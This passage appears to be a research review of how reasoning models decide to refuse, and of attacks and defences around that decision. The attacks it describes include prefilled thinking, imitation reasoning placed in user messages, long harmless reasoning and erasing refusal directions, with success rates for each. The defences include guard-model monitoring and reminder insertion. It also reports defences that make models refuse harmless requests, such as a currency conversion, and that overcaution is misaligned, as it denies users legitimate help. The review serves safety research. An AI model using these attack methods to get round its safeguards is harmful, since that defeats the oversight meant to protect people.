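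The method saves a lot of training, but attack success is somewhat higher than with the full dataset. It is less clear whether the examples are useful because of the size of the drop, since the comparison doesn't include 700 examples chosen at random. Yong and Bach got a large improvement from only 50 randomly chosen examples, although those contained detailed safety reasoning and went into the original training mixture.

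The method's success also does not show that the model had intended to refuse. If the plateau instead reflects a harmful subject, a large drop still identifies a clearly harmful request that the model is about to answer, and such requests would be sensible training examples under either interpretation.

### Less thinking, more refusals

In another experiment, Yin and colleagues cut the thinking short at different points, inserted the closing tokens and made the model answer. With less thinking, the drop was smaller and the model refused more often. Yong and Bach cite a similar finding, that reasoning models become much safer when forced to answer without thinking. They suggest this is because the models have no chance to produce justifications for complying.

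The smaller drop after a shorter trace suggests that the closing tokens don't suppress the refusal alone. Something in the later thinking, such as an excuse or a partly drafted answer, seems to contribute, and the attention heads then pick it up at the end. The drop may therefore mark the point where the probe can detect the effect of the earlier text. The abrupt ending itself may also make the model more cautious. Removing only the excuses or the draft, while keeping the trace the same length, would help to separate these explanations.

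## How the decision is shared between hidden states and written reasoning

A refusal could depend on the text of the trace or on something in the hidden states that isn't visible in the text. To find out which, researchers have to change one and hold the other fixed. This is hard because text affects a model only through hidden states, but they can separate the model's own processing of the request from the influence of the written trace. If they copy only the words of a trace into a fresh run and the outcome changes, the words must be responsible.

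### Keeping, removing and rewriting the trace

Yang and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on the distilled Llama model, using 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench that it refused under ordinary conditions. They steered the model toward compliance and varied the trace it had when it answered. The table shows how many of the 100 requests it complied with:

| Trace | Without steering | With steering |
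|---|---|---|
| Original trace, which led to refusal | 0 | 39 |
| No trace | Not reported | 70 |
| New trace, written under steering | 48 | 94 |

In the top row, the words stay the same and only the hidden states change. Steering reversed 39 refusals, or 43 when the researchers took the steering direction from the end of the thinking instead of the end of the prompt. Similar steering removes nearly all refusals in chat models, so something about a reasoning model with a finished trace makes it harder to steer.

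The left-hand column shows the effect of the written reasoning alone. With steering off, the model read a trace it had written under steering and complied with 48 requests instead of none. The paper's abstract describes this as retaining 48% of the steering effect, but 48% is the share of all requests that the model complied with. Measured against the 94 in the bottom row, 48 is about half of the effect.

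As the bottom row shows, the model still refused 52 requests with the new trace and no steering, but only six with steering. The model's internal representation of the request therefore still affected its decision after a trace that favoured compliance.

The two influences also seem to reinforce each other. If steering alone and the new trace alone had worked on entirely different requests, they would have covered 39 + 48 = 87 requests. Used together, they worked on 94, so at least seven requests needed both. Grading errors could explain a difference that small, since the grader agreed with human labels on only 86% of 50 test responses. The steering figures are also the best from several versions of the intervention.

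### What the 70% leaves open

Yang and colleagues conclude from the rise from 39 to 70 that the original trace actively works against the steering. Supporting that conclusion requires the compliance rate with no trace and no steering, which the table does not include. If that rate were 30, steering would make the model comply with 40 more requests without a trace and 39 more with one. The original trace would still favour refusal, but it would not be counteracting the steering in particular. If the rate were close to zero, their interpretation would be much stronger.

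Yin and colleagues found that poorly aligned models refused more often when their thinking was cut short, which gives some reason to expect a low figure. But Yang and colleagues used only requests that the model had refused after its original trace, so changing the trace could only raise compliance.

The model may have been close to complying in some of those refusals. Yin and colleagues measured a compliance rate of 32% for the same model on JailbreakBench, where Yang and colleagues measured none. Different grading may explain part of the gap. Yang and colleagues also had the model choose the most likely token at every step, which hides how often it would comply under ordinary sampling. Sampling a new trace without any steering might have turned several refusals into compliance, and that number would be a fairer baseline for the 48 than zero.

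The missing figure also matters for a defence the paper suggests, which is to suppress the trace when the hidden states signal a refusal. The paper's only result without a trace is 70% compliance under steering, which is weak evidence of how the defence would work on an unaltered model.

The experiment also doesn't show which part of a trace matters. On informal inspection, the original traces emphasised ethical reasons and the steered ones left them out, but the researchers did not test whether removing those reasons would change the outcome. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that, in this same model, the opening sentence could determine the outcome on some prompts. The steered traces may have worked because they opened differently, regardless of the arguments that followed.

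### Changes that last through the thinking

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi also studied the distilled Llama model in an earlier paper, *Adversarial Manipulation of Reasoning Models using Internal Representations* (2025). They identified a "caution" direction in the hidden states during thinking, and found that altering hidden states only while the model wrote its trace was enough to control the final response. This fits the view that the model decides whether to refuse while thinking. But the alteration changes both the words in the trace and the stored hidden states that the model uses when it answers, so this experiment can't separate their effects the way reusing traces does.

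Other researchers have made the change before the thinking starts. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) studied how models decide whether to call an external tool, such as a search engine. Probes predicted the choice with over 90% accuracy before the first word of thinking. Steering along that early signal reversed between 7% and 79% of the choices, depending on the model and benchmark, while steering along an unrelated direction reversed none. The trace often included a justification for the new choice, and in those cases the text seems to have followed the hidden state. The wide range suggests that the early signal controls some decisions much more firmly than others.

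*TrustMI* (2026) bears more directly on refusal. It studied a signal for how far an assistant trusts its user, and tested Qwen3.5-9B on AgentHarm, a benchmark of multi-step harmful tasks. The researchers altered the signal in the user's turn but not in the model's thinking. The refusal rate still changed, so a full reasoning trace did not cancel the effect of the earlier alteration. The trace may even have passed that effect on, since the model wrote it after reading the altered turn.

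Thinking seemed to limit the side effects. When the researchers shifted the signal to make the model more cautious, its score on harmless tasks fell by 14.6 points without thinking and by 5.0 points with it. They also allowed the thinking model four times as many tokens, which may account for some of the difference.

### Refusal directions in four reasoning models

Arditi and colleagues found that erasing one direction disabled refusal in chat models with little harm to their other abilities. Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated the test on their four reasoning models using two directions for each, one computed from hidden states at the end of the prompt and the other from hidden states throughout the trace. The two directions generally had low cosine similarity, so the models may represent a coming refusal differently before and during thinking. However, the direction from the trace probably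 also reflects differences in subject matter between refusing and complying traces.

Erasing either direction made all four models more compliant on 24 requests that they all normally refused, but the effect was less reliable than in chat models. Six of the eight average StrongREJECT scores (one for each direction in each model) fell between 0.50 and 0.82. Individual scores varied widely, so a typical average reflected a mixture of full compliance and no useful answer.

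The distilled Llama model was the exception, averaging 0.89 when the researchers erased the trace direction but only 0.29 when they erased the prompt direction. In the other three models, erasing the prompt direction had a slightly larger effect. The small differences mean little with only 24 requests, but the large one agrees with the resampling evidence that the Llama model often decides to refuse after it starts writing.

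Traces that never finished scored zero, as refusals did, so a low average doesn't always mean that a model kept refusing. When the researchers erased the prompt direction in GPT-OSS-20B, about 40% of its traces failed to finish, compared with 2.4% normally. Some looped or turned to gibberish. Nearly all the responses it completed were compliant. In this case, the intervention was unreliable mostly because it disrupted the model's reasoning, and much less because refusal survived elsewhere.

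The contrast with chat models is also less sharp on a wider set of prompts. Across all 487 held-out prompts, at most about 10% still had average scores in the range that the researchers counted as refusal. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) found that erasing a single direction in Qwen3-14B raised compliance with harmful requests from 11% to 91%. A single direction can thus strongly influence whether a reasoning model refuses, even if it doesn't determine every outcome.

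The loss of general ability is better evidence of a difference between reasoning models and chat models. After the researchers erased the direction from the trace, scores on tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning typically fell by 5% to 30% in relative terms, so a model that had scored 50 might score 40. Yamaguchi and colleagues take this as a sign that refusal and general ability are partly entangled. Small disturbances might instead add up over thousands of tokens of thinking, which would hurt a reasoning model more than a chat model even if refusal were equally separable from general ability in both.

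Some kind of entanglement also occurs in models without a thinking stage. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports that removing refusal from the chat model Llama-3.1-8B lowered its accuracy on moral judgments from 75% to about 60%. Accuracy barely changed in OLMo-3-7B, another chat model.

### A signal for whether the reasoning fits

*A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models*, presented at a 2026 ICML workshop, proposes how GPT-OSS-120B settles disagreements between its first reading of a request and its written reasoning. Only an abstract appears to be public, and it gives no figures, so the account is best treated as a hypothesis.

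The researchers steered the model and supplied alternative reasoning, and they distinguish three signals:

| Signal | What it seems to track | What happened when researchers changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | How harmful the request looks before any thinking | Behaviour shifted smoothly, but strong changes damaged general ability |
| Refusal | Whether the model refuses | The model fell into endless deliberation |
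| Mismatch | Whether the trace fits the request | The model either complied at once or doubted itself and went round in loops |

The refusal signal was the best of the three at separating refusals from compliances, but it was poor at controlling them. The endless deliberation resembles the unfinished traces that Yamaguchi and colleagues saw in the smaller GPT-OSS-20B.

In the proposed account, the harmfulness signal supplies a first impression and the trace supplies a second opinion. The mismatch signal then sets how much the second opinion counts. Written reasoning overrides the first impression only when the model trusts it, where "trust" means the weight the trace receives. The abstract gives no formula, but a simple version of the idea would be

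tendency to refuse = (1 − *g*) × first impression + *g* × verdict of the trace

where *g* runs from 0, when the trace counts for nothing, to 1, when it decides everything. Suppose the request to unlock a sleeping brother's phone makes a first impression of 0.9 in favour of refusal, and the trace argues that the brother has agreed, for a verdict of 0.1. If the trace fits the request poorly and *g* is 0.2, the tendency to refuse is 0.74. If it fits well and *g* is 0.9, the tendency falls to 0.18.

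The main evidence is that, for some harmful requests, neither harmless-looking reasoning nor a change to the mismatch signal overcame refusal alone, but the two together did. This could be because the mismatch signal controls the weight of the trace, or because the two changes are separate pushes toward compliance, each too weak to succeed alone. The same two explanations fit the results from Yang and colleagues, where steering and a new trace together achieved more than either did alone.

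A harmless request paired with a trace that argues for refusal would show whether the signal controls the model's trust in its trace or simply pushes it toward compliance. Shifting the signal toward more trust should increase refusals if it controls trust, and reduce them if it only pushes toward compliance. The abstract mentions no such test, and one of its findings fits the trust account poorly. GPT-OSS models usually respond to harmful requests with traces that argue for refusal, so trusting those traces more should make refusals firmer, but the model complied at once.

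The idea that first impressions and refusals are separate has better support in this family of models. In GPT-OSS-20B, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* found a cosine similarity of 0.16 between the harmfulness signal at the end of the request and the later refusal signal. The similarity was higher within the trace, at 0.49. The study also found that supplied reasoning could reverse the model's decisions in both directions, although it tested only 17 requests. This reasoning moved the hidden states along the refusal direction, but it moved them as far along about one in five random directions, so it is unclear whether the refusal signal caused the reversals.

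### Whether models notice a poor fit

For a mismatch signal to work as proposed, a model has to detect when its reasoning doesn't belong with the request. Models are bad at reporting this. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) altered half of the traces that four models, including GPT-OSS-120B, had written for science, mathematics and general knowledge questions, then asked the models whether anyone had tampered with the trace. Even when warned of possible tampering, the models did at best modestly better than guessing, and often no better. Without the warning they performed at chance. They were about as good at spotting changes to another model's trace as to their own.

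Most of these changes, however, would have left reasoning that still fit the question, such as a paraphrased trace or one that another model wrote for the same question. The models did best when the researchers inserted a step unrelated to the problem. When told that such a step was present, GPT-OSS-120B located it 42.5% of the time and a large Qwen3 model 89.5% of the time, while all four models almost never located a paraphrased or missing step. This suggests that models are much better at detecting reasoning that doesn't fit the question than reasoning that isn't theirs.

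A model might also detect a change without being able to report it. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) trained probes on hidden states after altered and unaltered traces. Its results suggest that models represent their own reasoning differently from the same reasoning in another style. Neither study involved harmful requests, so it is unknown whether such a signal affects how much a model relies on its trace when deciding whether to refuse.

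## What happens when someone else writes the reasoning

Napa and colleagues found that models are bad at noticing when someone has altered their reasoning. Whether they follow the altered reasoning is a separate question. If a model accepts a conclusion someone else wrote, its decision depends heavily on the text, whereas its own reading of the request matters more if it returns to the answer it would have given anyway.

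Outsiders can influence a trace in at least three ways, which differ in how much the model still writes:

| Route | What the outsider writes | What the model writes | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text placed in the thinking | The start of the trace, or all of it | The rest of the trace and the response | Anyone running open weights, and users of some commercial interfaces |
| Imitation thinking in a message | Part of the prompt | The whole trace and the response | Any user |
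| A request that leads to long harmless reasoning first | Only the request | The whole trace and the response | Any user |

### Borrowed openings

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, gave six models the first 200 words of another model's trace and let them continue. The openings came from the least safe and the safest of five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4o then judged the final responses to the 313 StrongREJECT requests, and the safety score is the percentage it considered safe:

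| Model | No supplied opening | Openings from Qwen 1.5B | Openings from Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 14.01 | 13.31 | 51.12 |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 35.94 | 20.77 | 63.58 |
| Distilled Llama 8B | 57.83 | 45.05 | 71.24 |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 67.75 | 47.59 | 69.33 |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 72.20 | 35.14 | 74.44 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 95.21 | 76.68 | 84.35 |

As a control, the 1.5B and 32B models also continued their own openings. Their scores changed by only 0.7 and 2.2 points, which is within the noise for 313 requests. Supplying an opening therefore has little effect by itself, and the large changes must come from which model wrote it.

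The unsafe openings cut the scores of the other four distilled models by 36.4% on average, while the safer openings raised scores by 91.7%. The second effect looks much larger, but the figure is an average of four relative gains, and the weakest model dominates it. That model gained 265%, while the 14B model gained 2%. Adding up the four scores before calculating the percentage gives a pooled gain of

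(255.27 − 175.53) / 175.53 ≈ 45%

For the unsafe openings, both methods give about 36%. The two effects are almost the same size in percentage points, with an average loss of 21 and an average gain of 20.

The openings clearly influenced the outcome but did not fully determine it. Models that continued the same unsafe openings still had scores ranging from 13 to 77.

A model's usual safety score also did not reliably predict how well it would resist the borrowed text. The 32B model was the safest of the distilled models, yet it lost half its score and ended up below the 14B and Llama models. Perhaps much of its advantage came from how its traces began, the part the borrowed text replaced.

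Two hundred words is far more than the single opening sentence that sometimes determined the outcome in the distilled Llama model. A trace that long may already contain part of a harmful answer, so the experiment can't show whether the models adopted the other model's stance or just finished an answer it had started.

All the requests were harmful, so the gain from the safer openings may also reflect some extra caution. In further tests, Peng and colleagues found that flawed openings could make models refuse too much or get mathematics problems wrong. Models seem to follow reasoning written for them whether it is sound or flawed, so a refusal that follows such reasoning is weak evidence of better judgment.

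### Whether unfamiliar text does damage

Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which had different training data from the distilled models, became less safe even with the 32B model's openings. Its score fell from 95.21 to 84.35. This may be because unfamiliar text disrupts a model's reasoning regardless of what the text recommends.

But these openings were "safer" only compared with those of other distilled models. The 32B model that wrote them gave unsafe responses to about 28% of the requests, compared with about 5% for Qwen3-4B. If Qwen3-4B followed some of the openings that had led the 32B model to comply, its score would fall even if unfamiliar text didn't make it less safe. This explanation is plausible because Qwen3-4B lost 11 points, about half the gap between the two models. Peng and colleagues could test it by using only openings from traces in which the 32B model went on to refuse.

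Evidence from harmless questions also suggests that content matters more than unfamiliar style. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between pairs such as independent and blockbuster games. They kept only the questions that a model answered the same way across seven rewordings, then supplied reasoning that argued for the other option. They measured "detection", whether the model said when asked that someone had inserted the text, and "resistance", whether it moved away from the conclusion the text favoured.

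Claude Opus 4.5 resisted the inserted text 48.6% of the time when it took the form of thinking. The model detected the insertion in about 35% of cases and never denied writing text that was its own. The most effective way of asking raised detection to 95%. Resistance and detection were only loosely connected. In about a quarter of cases the model resisted without detecting the insertion, and in 11% it detected the insertion but went along with it.

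When Wang and colleagues varied the inserted text, an unfamiliar style mainly affected whether the model detected the insertion. Whether the model resisted it depended mainly on whether the text contradicted the model's usual preference. If the same holds for refusals, an unfamiliar style alone should do little to change the decision, but it may not hold because the experiments tested low-stakes preferences. For closed models, the researchers had to put the imitation thinking in the visible answer because they couldn't access the real thinking block.

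Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) found similar evidence in chat models. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, they used prefills to make ten open models start harmful answers, then asked the models whether they had meant what they wrote. On average, the models said they had intended 25.3% of these answers. When they disowned an answer, they mostly gave safety as the reason. Removing the refusal direction from six of the models nearly eliminated the difference between how often they said they had intended prefilled answers and natural ones. The models may therefore have disowned the prefilled answers because they would normally refuse to give such answers, without recognising that someone else had started them. However, removing a random direction often reduced the difference too, so the refusal direction probably doesn't fully explain the result.

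### Harmful thinking followed by a refusal

Text placed in a model's thinking can make the thinking harmful without making the final response harmful. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested open models on 179 clearly harmful requests in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*. For most of the reasoning models, including those in the DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 families, successful attacks typically produced harmful content almost entirely within the thinking, and a refusal often followed.

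The researchers count these cases as successes because they found that the harmful content in the thinking was typically well organised, often as step-by-step instructions. Peng and colleagues, who judged only the final response, would have counted many of them as safe. Both choices are reasonable, but only the final response shows whether the model ultimately refused.

These late refusals are almost the reverse of the "refusal cliff". Yin and colleagues found a signal that looked like refusal during the thinking but disappeared at the end, whereas here the model refuses only after compliant thinking. A supplied opening can evidently control much of what a model writes in its trace, but it doesn't fully determine whether the model refuses in its final response. Struppek and colleagues don't report how often these late refusals happened, so it is hard to tell how much is still undecided when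 the thinking ends.

Their headline figures also need some care. They tried 115 supplied openings on each request and counted the request as a success if any one of them worked. By this measure, attacks succeeded on nearly 100% of requests for most of the large models tested, but on 75% for Qwen3-Next Thinking and on 25% for GPT-OSS-120B when the text went into its thinking. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of working, the success rate over 115 attempts would be

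1 − (1 − *p*)^115

If each of 115 independent tries has a 1.2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 75%. If each has a 0.25% chance, it is 25%. Real attempts are neither independent nor equally effective. On Qwen3-Next Thinking, for example, the best single type of opening, which had five versions, succeeded on about 32% of the requests. Even without supplied text, DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful response to 83% of the requests over 115 tries.

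After the inserted text, GPT-OSS-120B usually explained briefly why the request was not allowed and then refused, as one would hope from a model trained to consult safety rules in its thinking. This suggests that a trace can still end in refusal after a bad opening. But text tailored to the model was much more successful than the generic text that produced the 25% figure, so the model's resistance depends heavily on the inserted text.

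### Reasoning that arrives in the user's message

An outsider without access to the model's thinking can instead imitate it in an ordinary message. The chat template marks this text as the user's, so the model should treat it as an unsupported claim by a stranger. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models often fail to do this because they infer who wrote a text partly from its style. Because of this "role confusion", text that reads like the model's own thinking gets some of the trust the model normally gives its thinking.

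They tested such messages on six OpenAI models, which were two GPT-OSS models, o4-mini and three versions of GPT-5. Another language model wrote the imitation reasoning. The models complied with at most 4% of the StrongREJECT requests when asked directly, but with about 60% on average when the message included the imitation. Rates with the imitation ranged from 17% for one of the GPT-5 models to more than 80% for o4-mini and the GPT-OSS models.

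Persuasive argument is an unlikely explanation for the imitation's success. When the researchers replaced its reasons with absurd ones that had no bearing on whether the request was acceptable, the success rate was 60%, compared with 63% for plausible reasons. They then kept the argument but had a language model rewrite it without the target model's characteristic style, and success fell from 61% to 10%. Rewriting can also change other things, such as how confident a passage sounds, but such a change would have to be quite important to explain so large a drop.

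The result with absurd reasons is also some evidence against the proposal that GPT-OSS models check whether their reasoning fits the request before relying on it, because a model that did this should have rejected many of these arguments. The proposal could still be true if the models check only whether the reasoning is about the same subject as the request.

### Measuring whose words the model takes them to be

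Ye and colleagues looked for role confusion in the hidden states as well. They took neutral passages from the web and wrapped each one in the markers for five roles: system instructions, user, thinking, response and tool output. They then trained a linear probe to identify the role from the hidden state at each token. Because every passage appeared in all five roles, the probe could not use the wording and had to learn the effect of the markers. For any token *t*, it gives

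CoTness(*t*) = *P*(thinking | *h*_t)

where *h*_t is the hidden state at that token.

The first test was a short conversation about gardening with GPT-OSS-20B. With the correct markers, the model's thinking had an average CoTness of 85%, compared with 3% for the user's text and 5% for the responses. Style completely outweighed the markers, since the thinking still scored 83% when the researchers removed them all and 85% when they marked the whole conversation as the user's. In the latter case, the probe gave the thinking only a 2% chance of being user text.

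One conversation is weak evidence, but a larger test gave a similar result. In 200 real conversations and four open models, text written by users kept a 76% to 88% probability of being user text even when the markers labeled it as tool output.

In the attacks, the imitation reasoning had an average CoTness of 79%, compared with 68% for the model's genuine thinking. Removing the style lowered the imitation's average to 29%. Ye and colleagues also pooled 626 attempts, one with the style and one without it for each request, and sorted them into groups by CoTness. Attacks succeeded 9% of the time in the lowest-scoring group and 90% of the time in the highest.

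This pooled relationship mostly repeats the finding that style matters. A probe requires open weights, and of the six models, only the GPT-OSS models have them. The original attacks already worked on those models more than 80% of the time, while attacks without the style worked about 10% of the time across all the models. Knowing only whether the text had the style would therefore be enough to predict success rates close to 9% and 90%. The evidence would be stronger if CoTness also predicted which attacks succeeded among those with the style intact.

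A test on agents avoids part of this problem. In 1,000 attempts, the researchers hid the same unauthorised command in web pages that a model had to summarise, and varied only the text that framed it. The model obeyed 2% of the time when its hidden states represented the command least like user text, and 70% when they represented it most like user text. The relationship held after the researchers accounted for which role the framing text claimed. The result supports the broader claim that the role a model perceives affects what it does, though the test didn't involve forged reasoning.

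The probe results show that style and markers affect the hidden states in overlapping ways, but they don't rule out that models can tell forged reasoning from their own. Another part of the hidden state might distinguish the two, and a probe trained directly on genuine and forged reasoning could look for it. Claude Opus 4.5 can detect many insertions, which suggests that some information about authorship is available, although this ability seems to depend on style too.

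Role confusion may explain why GPT-OSS models resisted most text placed in their thinking but usually gave in to reasoning placed in a user's message. The text in their thinking had a generic style, whereas the reasoning in the user's message sounded like the model's own. The two studies used different requests and graders, so the comparison is rough. Ye and colleagues suggest that H-CoT, an earlier attack on reasoning models by Kuo and colleagues (2025), exploits the same flaw.

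They also warn against simply training models to discount anything that sounds like reasoning. A model that can't tell forged reasoning from its own would have to discount both. Its decisions might then depend less on its trace, which would make the trace a poorer guide to why it refused. As an alternative, they propose comparing the role a probe detects with the role the markers assign, and flagging large differences before the model begins to write. This wouldn't require the model to discount its own reasoning, but they leave it for future work.

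### Long harmless reasoning

An outsider can also influence the decision without supplying any reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B's refusal signal for harmful requests weakened as the harmless reasoning before them grew longer.

### Who can insert reasoning today

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can write part of its thinking, because they control all the text it receives. Access to commercial models is more limited than it was. Peng and colleagues, citing a 2025 Anthropic page, describe prefilling as widely available through commercial interfaces, but Anthropic has since withdrawn it from newer models. According to *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, models from Claude 4.6 onwards reject any prefilled response, and earlier models reject one when thinking is on.

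Anthropic also encrypts the full reasoning that users send back in later turns, and its interface checks that Claude wrote it. On several recent models, the interface now checks that the earlier messages, instructions and tools have not changed since Claude produced the reasoning. If they have, the user gets an error or can choose to continue without that reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says the extra check is meant to prevent others from extracting Claude's reasoning to train their own models. It does not present the check as a way to protect refusals. The check applies to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but only to accounts created since 31 August 2026 on Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5.

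According to OpenAI's *websocket events*, its interface can likewise return reasoning in encrypted form for use in later turns, which should make the reasoning difficult for users to edit. DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API*, by contrast, documents a beta feature that lets users write reasoning for the model to continue. Wang and colleagues also found 22 models that accepted some form of prefill through OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many companies, though not all accepted it in the thinking.

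These restrictions make it harder for outside researchers to repeat the experiment with borrowed openings on the strongest closed models. Users can still put imitation reasoning in an ordinary message, which is how Ye and colleagues tested o4-mini and GPT-5 without access to the models' thinking.

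## Correcting the reasoning while it is being generated

If text in a trace can push a model toward compliance, a defender should also be able to insert text that pushes it back toward refusal. The defender has an advantage over an attacker because whoever runs the model can read the trace as it appears and intervene only when something goes wrong.

In *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) tested a defence of this kind, SafeThink, on six open models that reason about images as well as text. Learning to reason seems to have made such models less safe. Attacks from Hades, a benchmark that pairs harmful instructions with images, succeeded 69.1% of the time on R1-Onevision but 19.1% on its base model. The researchers suspected that the models were still capable of the safer behaviour and that a small intervention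 could restore it without retraining.

### How SafeThink corrects a step

SafeThink uses a second model, Llama Guard 3, to watch the reasoning. Each time the reasoning model proposes a next step, the guard model scores the trace so far:

*r*_t = *R*(*x*, *z*_1, …, *z*_t)

Here *x* is the request, *z*_t is the proposed step, and the score runs from −1 to 1, with higher scores meaning safer text. SafeThink keeps the step if the score is at least 0. Otherwise, it discards the step, inserts the phrase "Wait, think safely", and has the model try the step again with that phrase in its context. The model then continues as usual.

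Suppose the reasoning model starts planning in its trace how to unlock the sleeping brother's phone, and the guard model scores that step at −0.4 (a made-up number). SafeThink would remove the plan and add the phrase, and the reasoning model might then write that the brother hasn't agreed to this.

The researchers chose the threshold after trying five values from −0.3 to 0.3. Raising it to 0 produced most of the safety gain, while going higher added little and made the models less accurate at mathematics. In a separate check, the share of complete responses that GPT-4 judged safe also levelled off, at about 90%, once guard scores passed 0. To find the phrase, the researchers had GPT-4 read unsafe traces and suggest short corrections, and looked for one that raised the guard's score a lot while changing the model's predictions only slightly, as measured by KL divergence.

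On Hades, SafeThink reduced the attack success rate against R1-Onevision from 69.07% to 5.65%. On JailbreakV-28K, which combines text jailbreaks with images, the rate fell from 63.33% to 5.74% for LlamaV-o1 and from 44.0% to 5.3% on average across the six models. SafeThink was less effective on FigStep, which writes the harmful request into the image. There, the rate for LlamaV-o1 fell from 60.2% to 17.2%. Accuracy on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about images, barely changed, falling from 65.20% to 65.00% in the paper's main example. In a timing test on five of the models, responses took 0.1 to 0.6 seconds longer on average.

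Ghosal and colleagues sampled three responses to each request and counted an attack as successful if any of the three contained harmful content, in either the trace or the answer. The chance that a single response was harmful is therefore lower than these figures. For LlamaV-o1 on JailbreakV-28K, it must have been between 28% and 63% without SafeThink, and between 2% and 6% with it. The drop is large anywhere in these ranges. But some of it may come from less harmful traces rather than more refusals, because models sometimes refuse after harmful thinking, and those responses still count as harmful.

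### How early the correction has to come

To find out how long the monitoring has to last, Ghosal and colleagues let SafeThink make corrections only in the first *m* steps of a trace. They tried this on three models, each with a different benchmark. Allowing corrections in the first one to three steps reduced attack success steeply, and allowing them in later steps made little further difference.

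This fits the evidence that the opening of a trace often determines the outcome. However, the inserted phrase "think safely" stays in the trace after the monitoring stops, so it can still influence the later steps. The experiment also didn't test correcting only the later steps, so it shows that early correction is usually enough but leaves open whether late correction would work too.

*SAFEPATH* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence about late correction. One version of the method needs no training or monitor and starts every trace with "Let's think about safety first". On 60 StrongREJECT requests, this lowered the harmfulness score from 49.2 to 14.8 for the distilled Qwen 7B model and from 37.3 to 9.8 for the distilled Llama model.

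The researchers also tried a similar reminder at the end of the thinking. Harmfulness was 30.4 points higher for the Qwen model and 18.1 points higher for the Llama model than with the reminder at the start. The scores were therefore about 45 and 28, so the late reminder did almost nothing for the Qwen model and gave the Llama model about a third of the early reminder's benefit. The sample is small and the two reminders were worded differently, but neither easily explains a gap of 30 points.

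### Whether reflection or the inserted words do the work

A reminder could help by making the model stop and reconsider, or by steering it toward a particular conclusion. SafeThink's phrase does both, but two SafeThink experiments help separate these effects.

In one experiment, Ghosal and colleagues sampled up to 20 candidates for the next step from each of three models, without the reminder phrase, and kept the one the guard model scored highest. Even the best of 20 scored below the threshold, whereas with the phrase, two candidates were enough to reach it. They conclude that under attack, the models have a near-zero probability of generating a safe next step.

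That can't be true of every request in the benchmark. For about 71% of the Hades requests, VLAA-Thinker, one of the three models, gave no harmful content in any of its three responses, even without a defence. The conclusion is more plausible for traces that are already heading toward compliance, where another attempt mostly produces another version of the same plan.

The other experiment compared phrases that prompt the model to reconsider. "Wait, think again" and a longer invitation to rethink step by step left the guard model's scores below the threshold, but versions that included the word "safely" raised them above it. However, this comparison used the guard model's scores rather than final responses, and a guard model may simply give higher scores to text that mentions safety.

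Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?*, started from a more hopeful view of reflection. They found that models often questioned themselves in traces that led to safe responses and almost never in traces that led to unsafe ones. Their method, SafeRemind, inserts a question about safety when the model seems to have stopped reconsidering. It detects this through the entropy of the model's prediction for the next token:

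*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

The sum runs over all possible tokens, and *p* is each one's probability. An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, and a 90–10 split has 0.33. SafeRemind checks the entropy at line breaks and inserts a reminder when it falls below 0.5.

Kim and colleagues call these moments "decision-locking points", but confidence about the next word is different from commitment to an outcome. A model can be almost certain to begin with "Okay" when it could still either refuse or comply. Models' spontaneous self-questions also came after an average entropy of about 1.3, well above the level that triggers a reminder.

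The method still raised the share of responses that a guard model judged safe on JailbreakBench, from 53% to 90% for the distilled Qwen 7B model. The share reached only 68% when the model wrote its own reminder for each request instead of using a ready-made one. Kim and colleagues found that the model's own reminders were often ambiguous in tone, which they attribute to the model seeing the harmful request as it wrote them. The gap suggests that the act of reflecting was not the main cause of the improvement, since the model's own reminders would then have worked nearly as well as the ready-made ones.

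More explicit wording prevents more harmful answers but also does more damage to performance on harmless tasks. Jeung and colleagues trained the distilled Llama model to open its thinking with one of several phrases when it met a harmful request. The general reminder to think about safety reduced harmful answers on the BeaverTails benchmark from 36.2% to 7.7%, and "I think it's a harmful request" reduced them to 2.7%. But accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 90.4% to 84.0% with the general reminder and to 47.6% with the explicit phrase. In one published example, the model trained on the explicit phrase refused to work out a currency conversion. It had evidently learned to follow the phrase without checking whether the request was harmful.

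### The same defences on harmless requests

If the inserted words push a model toward refusal, they should also make it refuse more harmless requests. In Kim and colleagues' tests, SafeRemind raised refusals of harmless requests from 4.4% to 19.2%. The refused requests included factual questions, such as what kind of drug crack is. Inserting a reminder into every trace raised the rate to 31.6%, so selective insertion led to fewer of these refusals, but it also left more unsafe responses.

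Ri and colleagues tested SafePath's untrained version and SafeRemind on the four models they used in their other experiments. They also tested Progressive Self-Reflection (PSR), from *Think Twice, Generate Once* (2025). PSR pauses generation at intervals and asks the model whether its text so far is harmful. If the model answers yes, it goes back and tries again. In the original design, a small predictor uses the hidden states for the prompt and the first few tokens to estimate how many checks the request needs. In Ri and colleagues' version, the checks stay out of the trace, so the model tries again without seeing any added safety text.

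The table gives attack success first and over-refusal second, both in percent:

| Model | No defence | PSR | SafeRemind | SafePath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
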